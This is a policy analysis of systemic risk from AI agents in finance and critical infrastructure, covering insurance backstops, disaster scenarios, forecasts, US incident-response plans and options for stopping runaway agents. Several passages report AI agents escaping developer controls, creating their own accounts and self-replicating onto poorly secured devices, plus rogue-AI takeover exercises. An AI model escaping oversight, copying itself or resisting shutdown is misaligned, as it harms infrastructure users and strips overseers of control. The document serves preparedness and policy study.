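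Agents add to this dependence. CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of financial respondents reported using agents, though 29% were only running pilots. If its agents fail, a bank that uses them to answer customers can fall back on a slower service for a day, but a bank that has let them take over its fraud checks may have to choose between stopping payments and letting payments through unchecked.

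Andrew Bailey chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England. On 31 August 2026, his *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) warned of both the risks of frontier AI and a disorderly fall in markets. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, reports that Bailey told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

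*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, simulates how a cyberattack on one of the five most active American banks could spread. The bank still receives payments but can't send any, so it accumulates money that other banks were counting on. On average, this affected 38% of the payment network. If the other banks then held back their own payments out of caution, the missing payments exceeded two and a half times the country's daily economic output. Much of the damage thus came through an organisational link, the banks' decision to wait. The study predates AI agents, but the mechanism would be the same whatever stopped the first bank's payments.

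The FSB's consultation paper of June 2026 proposed 12 practices for financial firms, including plans for losing an AI supplier and exercises that include AI-related cyberattacks. CNA reports that the paper also suggested limits on what agents may do and human approval for payments above a set size. The draft let firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final version, published on 15 October, dropped that idea, and PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final version's warning that agents "do not reason like humans". The change was sensible, because an agent's mistake can be repeated across a bank far more times than a clerk's. None of the 12 practices is binding.

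Banks also depend on suppliers that financial regulators don't supervise. JPMorganChase's *200 days into the frontier* (2026) notes that advances in AI are increasing companies' dependence on data centres, telecommunications, water and power. *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (Almazora, 2026) reports that by August the bank's chief executive had drawn more than 40 companies from banking, energy, telecommunications and transport into a coalition on AI risks. The coalition may help firms identify the suppliers they share.

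### Insuring a loss that strikes everyone at once

An insurer can afford to replace burnt houses because only a few of its clients' houses burn in any year. An insurer that covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss, should expect to pay an average of $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $130 million in a year. If they all come from one shared fault that strikes once a century on average, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer owes $10 billion in the year the fault strikes.

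Insurers can spread the risk of hurricane damage by covering several coasts, but a faulty update or flawed model can reach clients on every continent in the same hour. Signing up more clients therefore increases the total an insurer might have to pay. Insurers respond by charging more, capping payouts and excluding the worst cases. After the CrowdStrike failure, the analytics company Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, had lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that.

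Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. A company's claim may therefore depend on who was behind the attack, which investigators may not know for months, if ever.

With a public backstop, the government agrees in advance to pay part of the losses above a set level. The United States has had one for terrorism since 2002. Under the terms Congress renewed in 2019, an insurer first pays claims equal to 20% of its yearly premiums in the covered lines of insurance, and the government then pays 80% of the rest, up to an overall limit. An insurer with $1 billion in those premiums and $5 billion in claims would pay $1.16 billion, and the government $3.84 billion. Insurers can sell cover on these terms because they know roughly how much they can lose.

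That programme applies only to acts the government certifies as terrorism, so it would not cover an agent's accident or a failed update. A backstop for agents would work better if the size of the loss triggered it, whatever the cause. Otherwise companies would wait for money while officials argued over whether the cause was an accident, an attack or a loss of control.

Critics object that this kind of cover weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose a safeguard would cut a company's yearly chance of losing $100 million from 2% to 1%. The safeguard is worth $1 million a year to a company with no insurance. If insurance pays 80% of the loss and costs the same with or without the safeguard, the safeguard is worth only $200,000 a year. An insurer could offer a discount to careful clients, but it has less reason to inspect clients if the government takes on most of its worst losses.

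The objection holds for a backstop that is free and unconditional. It is a weaker argument against having any backstop, because few governments would let the payment system collapse, and companies know it. In effect, companies already have a backstop without paying for it or accepting any conditions. A formal scheme could charge for cover and refuse it to firms whose agents can make large payments without approval, or that have never tested whether they can operate without their main AI supplier. The price would be hard to set, because no agent has yet caused a loss on this scale.

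## Which disaster scenarios guide planning, and how likely are they?

No AI agent has yet caused a disaster, so planners work from hypothetical ones. The US government held its first exercise with companies on AI security incidents in June 2024. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* describes the four-hour event at a Microsoft office in Virginia, where more than 50 specialists practised sharing information about an incident involving one AI system. Later scenarios involve failures across a whole country. A scenario can be worth rehearsing even if it is unlikely, but its likelihood matters more when a government decides how much to spend on preventing it.

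### An accident among interacting agents

In this scenario, an automatic program makes a faulty change that reaches many sites at once. AI agents at the affected companies respond by moving work elsewhere or reversing one another's changes, which overloads services that were still working. The disruption then outlasts the batteries, water tanks and cash that people rely on. Most published scenarios start with an attack instead, so the evidence for this one comes mainly from real outages.

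Two outages at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, are good evidence that one change can break many sites at once. Cloudflare failed for about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November 2025, and on 5 December it failed for about 25 minutes for 28% of the applications it serves. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), both outages followed a configuration change that the company sent to data centres in hundreds of cities at the same time. The first change was an automatic update to a system that uses AI models to recognise bots. The second was meant to protect customers from a flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. Cloudflare already released new software in stages, and after these outages it promised to do the same with configuration changes.

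The evidence is weakest for the step in which agents' reactions to one another turn a digital outage into a lasting loss of power or water. That step rests on laboratory experiments and fiction. Even the cost of past outages is uncertain. TechTarget's *If technology breaks, can you keep your business running?* cites preliminary estimates of insured losses from Amazon's October 2025 outage that range from $38 million to $581 million.

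In November 2026, T.J. Marlin, who runs the AI safety company Guardrail Technologies, suspected a chain of this kind. Marlin told the Los Angeles Times (*‘It’s not fine’*, 2026) that so many failures in a few days were "statistically improbable" and pointed to a shared supplier, update or dependency, such as AI. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, thought a common agent very unlikely but could not rule it out.

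Rob Karas of CISA compared recent network outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found that they were up only "a little bit", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). His count weakens Marlin's argument, which assumes the number of failures was unusual. But a count can hide a change in severity, because a nationwide ground stop and a minor website failure may each count as one outage.

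### An attack on several sectors at once

In CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, Andrew Faulhaber, a visiting fellow at that Washington research centre, describes an attack in 2030. Power fails across the United States, people can't get money from their banks or buy food and petrol, and flights stop. Traffic lights and phone lines are down, and hospitals are running out of backup power. The government doesn't know who is responsible or what they want. This is the opening of a commentary rather than an exercise, and Faulhaber does not explain how the attacker got in. He calls the scenario "unnervingly plausible" but gives no probability. It seems to require about five steps:

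1. The attacker gets into the networks of many essential services.
2. Agents find a way from the office computers to the systems that run those services.
3. They learn enough about unfamiliar equipment to stop it.
4. The attacker stops enough of it at the same time to affect several sectors.
5. The disruption outlasts manual control, spare parts and stored fuel.

Volt Typhoon kept its access to some American networks for at least five years, so the first step, gaining and keeping access, has the best evidence. No published test has measured whether agents can keep many sites out of action, which makes that last step the least supported.

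The fourth step may be easier than it looks, because a long blackout alone could cause nearly everything in Faulhaber's description. An attacker who brought down the grid for long enough would not have to attack the banks and telephone companies too, so the length of the blackout matters more than the number of sectors attacked.

George Franco, a retired US Army officer, explains in Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) why such a blackout might last. When a disaster strikes one part of the United States, crews and supplies come from other parts of the country. If several regions are in trouble at once, each has less help to send.

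After the November outages, Marcus Rogers, a computer forensics specialist at Purdue, told the Los Angeles Times that if a small human error could stop essential systems so easily, a deliberate attack on them should be easier still. This is only partly right, because an attacker would first have to get access to the FAA's network, while the technician who flooded it already had permission to connect equipment.

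### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

The most detailed published exercise on loss of control comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the same scenario, held over two months from spring 2025. The 50 participants played the president's chief national security advisers. They included seven current or former senior government leaders, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of people with government experience, while another had only one such person among its 12 members.

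In the first round, participants learned that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. It had struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that run water and power systems. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was behind them.

In the second round, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through networks around the world and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

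The participants' advice in the first round depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would quickly need China's help to lock down networks, which the United States could hardly request while mobilising against China.

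Participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Every group wanted to shut down infected systems but doubted the government could. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they relied on the government's general list of critical sectors.

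In the second round, every group wanted to strike back at the agents but did not know how. Ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Two groups discussed what the public should do. Some members thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for recovery.

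Smith and colleagues draw three main lessons: the government needs a fast way to analyse AI systems and identify who is behind an attack, infrastructure needs secure backups, and the response plan needs to be written before the crisis. RAND may repeat the exercise with some of these improvements in place to see which help most.

The exercise is good evidence of what officials would lack in a loss-of-control crisis, but not of whether such a crisis will happen, because the researchers chose the scenario and the participants had to accept it.

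### Could an AI system keep itself running?

To cause the crisis RAND describes, agents would have to escape their developer's controls, break into other organisations, copy themselves onto machines their developer doesn't own, survive attempts to remove them, and take over physical equipment. The evidence is strongest for the first two steps, which OpenAI's agents took in July 2026. But those agents depended on computers that OpenAI controlled, and the company could stop them once it had found them all.

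Evidence is weakest for the step in which agents survive on other people's machines. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" (Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*). Greg Notch, technology chief of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched".

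On 12 October, Anthropic published experiments testing whether AI models could find poorly secured devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes, copy themselves onto them and keep spreading. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that small models could do many of the individual tasks but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic expected any real spread to be slow, but thought small models might manage it on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

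Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the paper, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought the possibility worth considering but said nobody knew how likely it was. Her view fits the evidence better than dismissing the risk or predicting when it will happen. The experiments make self-copying more plausible, but a model running on a hijacked television has little computing power and is still far from being able to control a factory.

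### What AI companies rehearse

In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for "the day after" a catastrophic AI event. The executives reportedly thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026) reprints the article.

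OpenAI confirmed on the record that it holds exercises on a range of scenarios, but said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The rest of the Axios report, including the claim that many industry insiders expect a major event within six to 12 months, comes from unnamed sources.

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* describes planning that is mostly about politics, although it compares these exercises to the Pentagon's war games. The companies expect a public revolt and an attempt in Congress to stop AI development, and they want to educate lawmakers before that happens. Nothing in the report suggests that they practise restoring water or power. Unlike RAND's exercise, theirs have no public scenario, list of participants or findings.

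### The published likelihoods

Forecasts of a catastrophe are hard to compare because they concern different events over different periods.

| Source | Event | Period | Likelihood | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgewater, an investment firm | "Economically destabilizing" attack | One year from November 2026 | One in three | The firm's judgement, alongside its data on attacks |
| More than 50 leaders interviewed by Axios | Constant and highly disruptive cyberattacks | 18 months from November 2026 | No number; unanimous | Conversations, mostly with unnamed people |
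| AI insiders quoted by Axios | "Major event" | Six to 12 months from October 2026 | No number; "many" expect it | Unnamed people |
| Survey of 272 experts | Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and mass-harm capabilities | To 2030 | 12% | Expert judgement |

Bridgewater's one-in-three figure comes from Attar and Habib (2026), in *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus*, published on 13 November. They write that the firm is managing money on the basis of this probability. They support their concern with data on attacks, reporting for example that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use by attackers had fallen from a month to 11 days. But they don't explain how they got from such trends to the figure or how large a loss would count, and they leave the economic effects to a later article. They also argue that investors who wait for clear proof will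 act too late. An investor may therefore prepare for an attack even when it is fairly unlikely.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) spoke to leaders ranging from enthusiasts for rapid AI development to its fiercest critics for their Axios column of 22 November, *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*. All of these leaders expected frequent disruption. Even the best case involved regular outages and small scares, such as a day without flights or access to a bank. VandeHei and Allen state that they are not forecasting, and they name only a few of their sources. They also attribute most of the November failures to efforts to secure systems against attack, which the FAA's later account of the ground stop does not support.

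Agreement among 50 people is less informative if they all get their information from the same places. If n people make estimates and any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent people. With 50 people and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about two. Nobody has measured the correlation among these leaders, but they work in overlapping circles and had all just seen the same outages.

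*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an expert survey, defines catastrophic harm more clearly, giving more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples. The $100 billion is over 18 times Parametrix's estimate of what the CrowdStrike failure cost Fortune 500 companies. Assuming the world carries on as it is, the experts put the chance of such harm within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 risk areas. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a figure of 12% for weapons and mass harm, an area that covers much more than attacks on infrastructure. The survey's estimate for weapons and cyberattacks stayed above 10% even with practical precautions.

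If the risk is the same every year, 12% over five years is about 2.5% a year, far below Bridgewater's 33%. Both estimates can still be right, because an attack could disrupt the economy without killing a million people or costing $100 billion.

### Five steps at even odds

Another approach is to multiply the chances of the separate steps. Suppose that each of the five steps in the attack on several sectors has a 50% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have. The chance that all five succeed is then

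0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.031,

or about 3%. The answer is very sensitive to the starting figure, which nobody knows. It rises to about 8% if each step has a 60% chance and falls to 1% if each has a 40% chance.

The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although one fact may affect them all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that agents are good at working with unfamiliar systems, in which case every step has an 80% chance of success. Otherwise every step has only a 20% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance on average, but the chance that all five succeed becomes

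0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ = 0.164,

or about 16%. Dependence can also lower the result, for example when an attacker's early success alerts the defenders.

Repeated attempts raise the total too. If one attempt has a chance p of success, n independent attempts have a chance of at least one success equal to

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of attempts | Steps independent | Steps depend on how good agents are |
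|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16% |
| 13 | 34% | 50% |
| 100 | 96% | 52% |

When the steps depend on how good agents are, the second column levels off near 50%. Agents that are good enough will probably succeed in one of the first few attempts, and another hundred attempts will seldom help agents that aren't. By coincidence, thirteen independent attempts give almost exactly Bridgewater's one in three, which shows how easily one can get any number by choosing a few assumptions.

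Neither 3% nor 34% is a forecast, because nobody has measured the probability of each step and the number of steps is itself a choice. Dividing the same attack into ten steps at 50% each would give 0.1%.

The chain of steps is more useful for choosing what to fix. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends treating forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools" because a decision-maker can learn little from a probability alone about which action would change it. If the steps are independent, cutting the probability of any one from 50% to 10% reduces the overall probability from about 3% to 0.6%. A government can therefore start with whichever step is cheapest to block. For a small waterworks, that may well be the last step, since practising manual control costs less than keeping every intruder out.

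### Decades of warnings

People have predicted a cyber catastrophe since at least 1991, when the security writer Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". In 2012 Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, described a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attackers derailed trains, contaminated water supplies and shut down the power grid across much of the country. Nothing on that scale has happened. Hackers did cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, but engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand.

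Critics take this record as evidence that serious physical damage is hard to cause and that the states most capable of it have good reasons to hold back. The record does limit how high the risk can have been. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe had been constant and above about 8%, the probability of going 35 years without one would have been below 5%. At a constant one in three per year, it would have been practically zero.

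Attar and Habib argue that the risk has risen sharply since models with strong hacking skills became free to download. They report that attackers' use of flaws that have no patch yet has roughly doubled since then. AISI's tests also show rapid change, since no model could complete the simulated corporate attack until April 2026. Attackers' abilities in 2012, or even in 2024, are therefore a poor guide to what they can do now.

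This is a strong objection to relying on the record alone, but it does not justify a figure as high as one in three. Lack of skill was only one of the things holding attackers back. The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon is not known to have used its access to cause an outage, and better AI models do not make a war with the United States more attractive to China. Better models make a bigger difference to criminals and small groups, who have less to fear from retaliation but also fewer resources to sustain a large attack. The risk has therefore probably risen more for local outages than for national ones.

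### Who gains from a forecast?

Many of the people who warn of a catastrophe have something to sell. Horacio Rozanski, who told VandeHei and Allen that this was the "fog before the war", is chief executive of Booz Allen, which sells security services. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out that when AI companies call AI dangerous, they appeal to investors by suggesting that only a few companies can build it safely, but they also frighten customers. Anthropic's share-sale prospectus lists existential risks to humanity, according to Tom's Hardware. Companies have a legal reason to mention such risks, because investors can sue over the ones they leave out.

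RAND paid for its exercise partly with gifts from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who also fund other work on the dangers of AI. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings. Officials may have the opposite bias, towards playing down the risk. President Trump, who said "It's fine" about the November outages, opposes strict regulation of AI and had reason to avoid a panic. Notch's scepticism deserves some extra weight because his company would gain more if people were alarmed.

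Bridgewater could profit if other investors came to share its view, but it stands to lose money if it prepares for an attack that never comes. Few other forecasters lose money when they are wrong. Its forecast period ends in November 2027, but a year without an attack would not prove it wrong. Someone who initially thought yearly risks of 33% and 3% were equally likely should still give the higher figure a 41% chance after such a year. If an attack does come, people could dispute whether it was "destabilizing" unless Bridgewater says beforehand how large a loss would count.

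## Who would lead the response, and how would services be restored?

If AI agents caused a large blackout in the United States, nobody would lead the whole response. The power company would repair its own systems, the FBI would look for a culprit, CISA would offer technical help, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) would look after people without water or heat. A federal plan divides the digital part of this work, but it is much better suited to an attack than to an accident.

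### The National Cyber Incident Response Plan

The plan dates from 2016, two years before Congress created CISA. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) is a draft replacement. Public comment closed in February 2025, and CISA does not appear to have issued a final version since. Matthews still called the update a draft after the outages of November 2026. The 2016 plan therefore still applies officially, but the draft is a better guide to how the agencies would work today.

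The plan grades incidents on six levels.

| Level | Meaning | Response under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0, white | Unconfirmed or insignificant | Normal work |
| 1, green | Unlikely to have wider consequences | Normal work |
| 2, yellow | Could have wider consequences | Parts of the plan may apply |
| 3, orange | Measurable effect expected on security, public safety or the economy | "Significant" incident, normally the full plan |
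| 4, red | Significant consequences expected | As for orange |
| 5, black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives | As for orange |

The Cyber Response Group, a committee of agencies led from the White House, chooses the level by consensus. If its members disagree, the National Security Council decides. For a significant incident, the agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to agree on priorities and timing, and they must form one if the incident could have catastrophic effects on infrastructure. This group coordinates the agencies but doesn't command them, since each keeps its existing powers.

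Under the draft, CISA helps victims protect and repair their systems, and warns others who may have the same weakness. The FBI and the Justice Department investigate, collect evidence and try to stop whoever is responsible. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence gathers what the intelligence agencies know. The affected organisation leads its own recovery, usually without government involvement if it is a private company.

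The plan covers only the digital side of an incident. A separate coordination group, working under FEMA's emergency framework, would handle burnt-out equipment, water outages and evacuations. The plan is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government. It gives nobody the power to order a private utility to disconnect or restart, so any such order would need authority from another law.

The Secretary of Homeland Security can open a special response fund by declaring a significant incident, but only after finding that other resources are probably insufficient. The declaration lapses after 120 days unless the secretary renews it.

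### A task force and an alliance

The White House's Super Intelligence Force has no announced role in running an emergency. President Trump created it on 4 October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, and consult groups ranging from religious organisations to infrastructure companies. The other members named include the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and the Pentagon's technology chief, but not the heads of CISA, the FBI or FEMA.

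Clayton would still matter in a crisis, because his own office leads the intelligence work under the response plan, and the task force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff. Direct reporting could speed up a decision, but it could also leave the president with competing advice from the task force and the Cyber Response Group. The administration has not said publicly whose advice would prevail.

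Nine infrastructure companies, including JPMorgan Chase, AT&T and four power companies, launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure in February 2026. Utility Dive describes the alliance as partly a response to federal cutbacks. In 2025 the administration made deep cuts at CISA and abolished the advisory council through which companies and officials could meet privately without antitrust worries. The alliance wants to write a protocol for a "polycrisis", such as a hurricane and a large cyberattack in the same week. Michele Guido, its executive director, pointed out that the government has plans for its own continuity and asked what "continuity of critical infrastructure" would look like.

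The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) says it had nearly 50 member companies from six sectors by September, with Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase as chair. Its members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which supply much of the computing that AI agents need. Chief executives from six more sectors, including food and health care, joined on 25 November.

That day the alliance also published advice for executives, *The Warning Before the Wave*. As Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs* summarises it, a company should know which services to protect first, how quickly it can act on a serious weakness, whether real tests have proved it can recover, and who is responsible for the remaining risks. Companies should also replace outdated technology behind essential services, test changes before rolling them out widely, and rehearse recovery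 with their suppliers.

This is good advice whatever causes the next outage, and the FAA's contractor should have followed it. But the alliance can't replace the government. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, told Utility Dive that such groups lack official intelligence and protection from antitrust law. Most of the alliance's members are also very large, though its chairman at the time, Ben Flatgard, said it wanted to learn from small utilities, many of which handle crises well even if they know less about cybersecurity.

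### One incident, from hour 1 to week 2

Suppose 60 power and water companies in three states use the same agent product to manage their computer accounts. Early one January morning, the agents misread a supplier's security notice and disable accounts that the control rooms need. Operators at the largest power company can no longer monitor or adjust their substations. A line overloads, others follow, and two million people lose power, though no attack has taken place.

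At hour 1, the operators know only that their screens have stopped updating, and they send crews to the substations. Power companies already have to report some disturbances to the Energy Department, but the broader federal rule on reporting cyber incidents was still under White House review in November (MeriTalk, *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*, 2026). CISA therefore depends partly on companies that choose to call. Once several have called, it can bring them together through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a standing partnership with industry. The incident might be rated yellow at this point.

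By hour 12, many mobile masts have run out of battery. The Cyber Response Group raises the severity level to orange or red, and the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. FEMA's separate group finds generators for hospitals and bottled water for towns. CISA notices that the victims share a product and asks its developer to suspend it. The FBI wants the affected computers left untouched as evidence, while the power company wants to wipe and restart them. The coordination group should settle this dispute, perhaps by copying a few disks before the company wipes the rest. Officials still can't rule out a hostile state, so they should avoid blaming anyone.

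By day 3, the FBI has found no intruder, and the developer's records show what the agents did. The developer has suspended its service, but a dozen companies run the product on their own machines using a downloaded model, so CISA has to contact each of them. Many households have used up their food and water. The Secretary of Homeland Security may now declare a significant incident to release extra money.

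By week 2, nearly everyone has power. Staff at some small waterworks are still running the pumps by hand because the few contractors who can rebuild the control systems are busy elsewhere. The lead agencies have to decide when to end the coordinated response, and once they do, the chair of the Cyber Response Group has 30 days to report on how well the coordination worked. The draft also provides for an independent inquiry by the Cyber Safety Review Board, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed that board's members in January 2025.

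### When there is no attacker to find

A runaway agent counts as a cyber incident under the draft. The definition covers any event on a computer network that endangers computers, data or the equipment they control, and it doesn't mention intent. The response is harder to apply, because much of it consists of finding an attacker. The agencies judge severity partly from threat intelligence and the geopolitical situation, which help a lot with Chinese hackers but very little with a program that no state directs. The FBI's main tasks are to identify, disrupt and help prosecute perpetrators.

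If the developer was negligent, there may be someone to prosecute after all. Its lawyers may then advise it to say as little as possible, even though responders need it to explain its agents' behaviour immediately. The draft lets technology companies take part in the response but can't require them to. A law that barred prosecutors from using information a developer volunteered in the first days might get answers sooner but make it harder to punish a reckless company.

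CISA's priorities are also moving towards hostile states. MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reports that the agency's October 2026 strategy gives lower priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", meaning preparation that doesn't depend on the cause. CISA has lost staff and can't prioritize everything, and Volt Typhoon is a documented threat. But all-hazards preparation is meant for emergencies such as an AI agent causing a failure with no attacker involved. The strategy partly makes up for this by concentrating on the systems whose failure would do the most harm, since those would need protection from accidents too.

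*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study done a year before the attack on Hugging Face, found weaknesses in detection, escalation and containment. Governments and developers had not agreed on the warning signs of a loss of control, and they relied heavily on developers' own tests, although a model may behave differently once it is in use. There was no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Firewalls and antivirus software might not be enough to contain a system, especially if it had gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed.

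In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) had already assessed the US government's readiness for three emergencies: a powerful system escaping control, a foreign actor stealing a model, and someone using a public model to develop biological weapons. They too found gaps in detection and response, some of which have since narrowed.

| Weakness | Position in early December 2026 |
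|---|---|
| No shared definition or warning signs | Still open |
| Little outside checking of developers | Partly closed: METR read OpenAI's records, but for six days and on OpenAI's terms |
| No threshold for an emergency | Still open |
| No general duty to report to CISA | Final rule under White House review in November |
| Too little practice | Partly closed: OpenAI confirms that it holds exercises but has published no findings |
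| Weak containment | Partly closed: OpenAI is building an automatic stop for tests |

The missing threshold matters most. The six severity levels depend on an incident's likely consequences, and there is no agreed way to estimate those for agents that have escaped but done no damage. Officials could reasonably rate such an incident green, even though agents are easiest to stop at that stage. A threshold based on behaviour would avoid this. For example, a rule could require developers to alert CISA whenever an agent gains administrator rights on another organisation's computers, even if it does nothing with them. If OpenAI had noticed the July attack on the weekend it happened, such a rule would have made it a federal matter that weekend.

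### Ways to stop an agent

The narrowest measure is to revoke the agent's access by disabling its accounts and keys. The organisation that owns the systems can do this within minutes, and it does little damage unless other programs share the same accounts. But an agent may have created accounts of its own, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

A developer can also suspend a model service, which stops every agent that depends on it. This hurts customers whose agents are harmless, including any hospital or utility that uses the model for its repairs. The cost depends largely on how well the developer can tell the dangerous agents from the rest. Suppose that a million agents are running, 100 of them are dangerous, and stopping a harmless one costs its owner $50 a day. Suspending them all costs about $50 million a day. If the developer has records good enough to narrow the search to 10,000 agents,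 and suspends only those, the cost falls to about $500,000 a day.

A utility can isolate its network instead. The pumps and breakers keep working, but staff lose remote control, help from suppliers and perhaps the data they use to match supply to demand. Isolation keeps an outside agent from sending further commands, whatever model it runs on, but doesn't remove an agent that is already inside the network.

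A developer can't stop an openly released model by suspending a service. People who have downloaded the model can run it on their own computers, and the developer can't switch off or repair those copies. Whoever owns the machines, such as a cloud company or the owner of a hijacked computer, would have to stop them. Openly released models also help defenders, as Hugging Face found in July, and defenders could still use them if a developer had suspended its service.

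Agents that copied themselves would make delay very expensive. If their number doubles every T days and responders remove a fraction r of them at once, the agents are back to their old number after

T × log₂[1/(1 − r)] days.

If the number of copies doubles every two days, removing 90% of them sets the spread back by less than a week, and removing 99% sets it back by about 13 days. A partial shutdown therefore helps only if responders use that time to repair the weakness that let the agents in. No agent is publicly known to have spread like this outside a test, and a real one would eventually run out of suitable machines.

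RAND has also examined much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, a worldwide internet shutdown, and specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue system. It finds none of them dependable. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres could also wreck the power grid. Shutting down the internet would stop payments and many phone calls, and deprive repair crews of the communications they need. The hunting programs might themselves get out of control. In an outage like the hypothetical one in January, any of the three could easily do more harm than the agents.

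| Measure | Who can take it | Who else it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke access | The owner of the systems | Staff and programs that share the accounts |
| Suspend a model service | The developer or its cloud provider | Every other customer |
| Isolate a network | The utility or other operator | Its remote staff, suppliers and trading partners |
| Shut down much of the internet | Governments and network companies together | Nearly everyone, including responders |

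A government should start with the narrowest measure that could work and decide in advance who may approve a broader one. But if an agent is spreading faster than responders can revoke its access, an hour of broad suspension may do less harm than a week of narrow ones.

### Restoring power and water

CISA now advises utilities to prepare for long periods without outside help. In guidance issued in May 2026, it tells operators to assume that an enemy is already inside their control systems and that telephone, internet and supplier connections are gone, according to POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift in How the U.S* (2026). They should be able to keep supplying essential customers for "weeks to months while isolated". In a classified exercise in December 2024, more than 200 people from 70 organisations practised for a long cyber conflict. MITRE (2025), the research organisation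 that hosted it, also concluded that operators and communities had to stop preparing only for one-off incidents.

Manual operation comes first because it can begin before anyone understands the fault, but it requires people, keys and paper records of the correct settings. A utility with 40 pumping stations might need three shifts of ten people, many of whom may never have opened a valve by hand.

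The next step is to rebuild the computers from clean backups, meaning copies made before the trouble began. A recent backup may contain the intruder's accounts or the agent's mistaken changes, while an old one lacks everything recorded since. Pump settings seldom change, so a waterworks loses little by going back a year. A bank can't go back even a day without losing records of payments, so it needs a separate, protected record of its transactions. An intruder could also get back into the rebuilt computers if the old passwords still work.

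CISA also warns about dependencies that appear only during recovery. After a utility disconnects from the internet, for example, a control program may fail to start because it cannot reach an online licensing server. A full rehearsal is probably the only reliable way to find such problems.

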